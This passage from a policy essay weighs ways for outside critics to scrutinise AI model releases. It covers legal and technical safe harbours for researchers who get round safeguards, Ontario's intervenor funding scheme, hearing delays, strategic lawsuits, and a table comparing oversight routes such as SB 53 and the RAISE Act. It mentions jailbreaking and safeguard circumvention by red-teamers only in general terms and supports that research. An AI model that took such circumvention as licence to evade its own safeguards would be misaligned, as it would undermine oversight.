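Researchers without inside access may need to get round a model's safeguards to test it, but AI companies' terms of service often forbid this. A company can close the researcher's account, and the researcher may also worry about being sued or prosecuted under computer misuse laws.

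In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked companies to make two commitments. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, perhaps with universities or another independent body deciding who qualifies. The technical safe harbour matters because a researcher whose account is suspended during a test can't finish it, even if nobody intends to sue.

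In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal computer crime law for good-faith security research. That policy does not bind private companies, and it suits research into security flaws better than tests of whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt research into AI trustworthiness from copyright law's ban on bypassing digital locks. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by many of the researchers behind the safe harbour proposal, suggested standard reports for flaws and a way to alert every developer whose models share them. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published terms for good-faith AI research that companies can adopt.

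A safe harbour protects evidence that a critic has already found. It doesn't give the critic a checkpoint, the developer's transcripts or a version of the model without safeguards, and it cannot make the developer reconsider a decision. It is most useful to critics who want to show that people can defeat the safeguards on a released model.

### Making the developer pay for its critics

Access and legal protection do little for critics who cannot afford the analysis. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free, according to an article republished on the California State Senate website. That sum, which excludes the investigators' time, is within the range estimated for an entire limited audit.

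Ontario tried a more independent way to pay for opposition. Under the Intervenor Funding Project Act of 1988, companies and public bodies that proposed large energy or environmental projects had to pay for objectors' lawyers and experts. It worked roughly like this:

1. A group that had permission to take part in a hearing applied for money before the hearing began.
2. A funding panel considered the application. Its members could not also decide whether the project went ahead.
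3. The panel asked whether the issues affected a significant part of the public, and whether the group would represent an interest that the hearing might otherwise miss.
4. It also checked that the group lacked enough money, had looked for other funding, had tried to cooperate with similar groups and had a clear plan for spending the award.
5. If the panel approved the application, the project's proponent had to pay.

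Paying in advance was the important part, because a small group of objectors that can recover its costs only after a hearing may be unable to hire a specialist in time. It also risks a large loss if the decision-maker refuses to reimburse it.

*Access and Impact* (1992), W. A. Bogart and Marcia Valiante's evaluation of the scheme for the Ontario government, was broadly favourable and recommended keeping funding with some improvements. It is harder to tell whether the scheme improved decisions, because the same hearing could not be held both with and without funded objectors. Ontario Hydro, the province's electricity company, withdrew a 25-year plan for new power stations in 1993 during a hearing with many funded objectors. The objectors had challenged the plan's assumptions, but a recession had also reduced demand for electricity, so the withdrawal cannot be credited to them alone.

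Ontario passed the law as a temporary trial and extended it once. The Conservative government elected in 1995 let it expire in 1996, after project proponents had complained about the cost and longer hearings. Its end therefore reflected a political choice about who should bear those costs, not a finding that funded experts had been useless.

An AI version of Ontario's scheme could require a developer to pay into a fund while an independent panel chose which critics to support. Critics would then no longer depend on the developer's goodwill to be invited back. But Ontario's objectors also had a hearing, and the decision-makers had to consider their evidence. The American laws described here give critics of a model no such hearing, so funding alone could improve their reports but would not require anyone to consider them.

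### Delay and strategic lawsuits

The strongest objection to a hearing is that it takes time. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about 11 weeks apart, so a three-month hearing on the first would have ended after the planned release of the second. A delay can also make people less safe. GPT-6 Astra resisted cyber jailbreaks better than its predecessor, so postponing it would have kept customers on a model with weaker safeguards. But it would also have kept a model more capable of cyberattacks off the market.

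A short, narrow review would avoid much of the delay. Officials could use experts vetted in advance and hold hearings only on errors that could change the conclusion. In the hypothetical trial with 40 novices, for example, a critic could show in an afternoon that the sample was too small. The reviewer could then ask for a larger trial without reopening the rest of the release decision. A limited release to vetted customers might continue in the meantime.

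Competitors could also use legal challenges to slow each other down. A rival that funded a series of objections could gain several months of sales even if every objection failed, and might also obtain trade secrets. This risk is a good reason to let only the attorney general enforce SB 53. But if the attorney general is busy, cautious or reluctant to upset a large local employer, nobody else can act on a valid complaint under that law.

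A self-interested plaintiff can still bring out useful evidence. Musk owns a competing AI company, but his lawsuit produced Kolter's testimony about the delayed models. Outside groups had been unable to obtain that evidence. Courts should judge such evidence on its merits while protecting secrets that would help the plaintiff's company.

Lawmakers could also let citizens sue for missing documents but not for an order to stop a release. Under the US Clean Water Act, citizens generally have to give 60 days' notice before suing, and they cannot sue over a violation that the government is already diligently pursuing in court. Similar limits for AI would let officials act first and let critics sue if they did not. The documents would arrive too late to stop most releases, but they could still influence whether the developer kept the model in use and how it tested the next one.

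The main routes differ most in who can start them and who gets to see the evidence:

| Route | Who can start it | What evidence it reaches | Who may see it | Can it stop or reverse a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Anyone can report an incident; only the attorney general can seek penalties | Risk summaries, incident reports and summaries about internal use | The public sees release summaries; officials see the rest | No |
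| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | State officials | Safety protocols and incident reports | The public sees protocols and the state's annual reports | No; it relies on penalties |
| Audits in California and Illinois | Developers in California's voluntary system; required annually in Illinois from 2028 | The records and systems the auditor examines | The auditor, and others if the findings are published | Not directly |
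| California's suit against OpenAI | The attorney general | Potentially incident lists, transcripts, logs and internal messages | The parties; the public sees open filings and trial evidence | A judge could order safeguards that delay later models |
| OpenAI's agreements with attorneys general | OpenAI's safety committee or the attorneys general | Internal safety information | The committee; the public gets an annual report | Yes, the committee can halt a release |
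| FTC, Senate and parliamentary inquiries | Officials and legislators | Company documents and testimony | Investigators; the public sees hearings and published findings | Not directly |
| Protected reports by employees | Employees covered by whistleblower law | Internal evidence the employee knows about | Officials or managers, not normally the public | Only if the recipient acts |
| Safe harbour for researchers | Researchers, if the company agrees | Results from models they can already use | The public, after responsible disclosure | No |
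| Funded objectors, as in Ontario | Groups approved by an independent panel | Expert analysis of evidence in a hearing | The hearing's participants and usually the public | Yes, if the hearing has power over the release |
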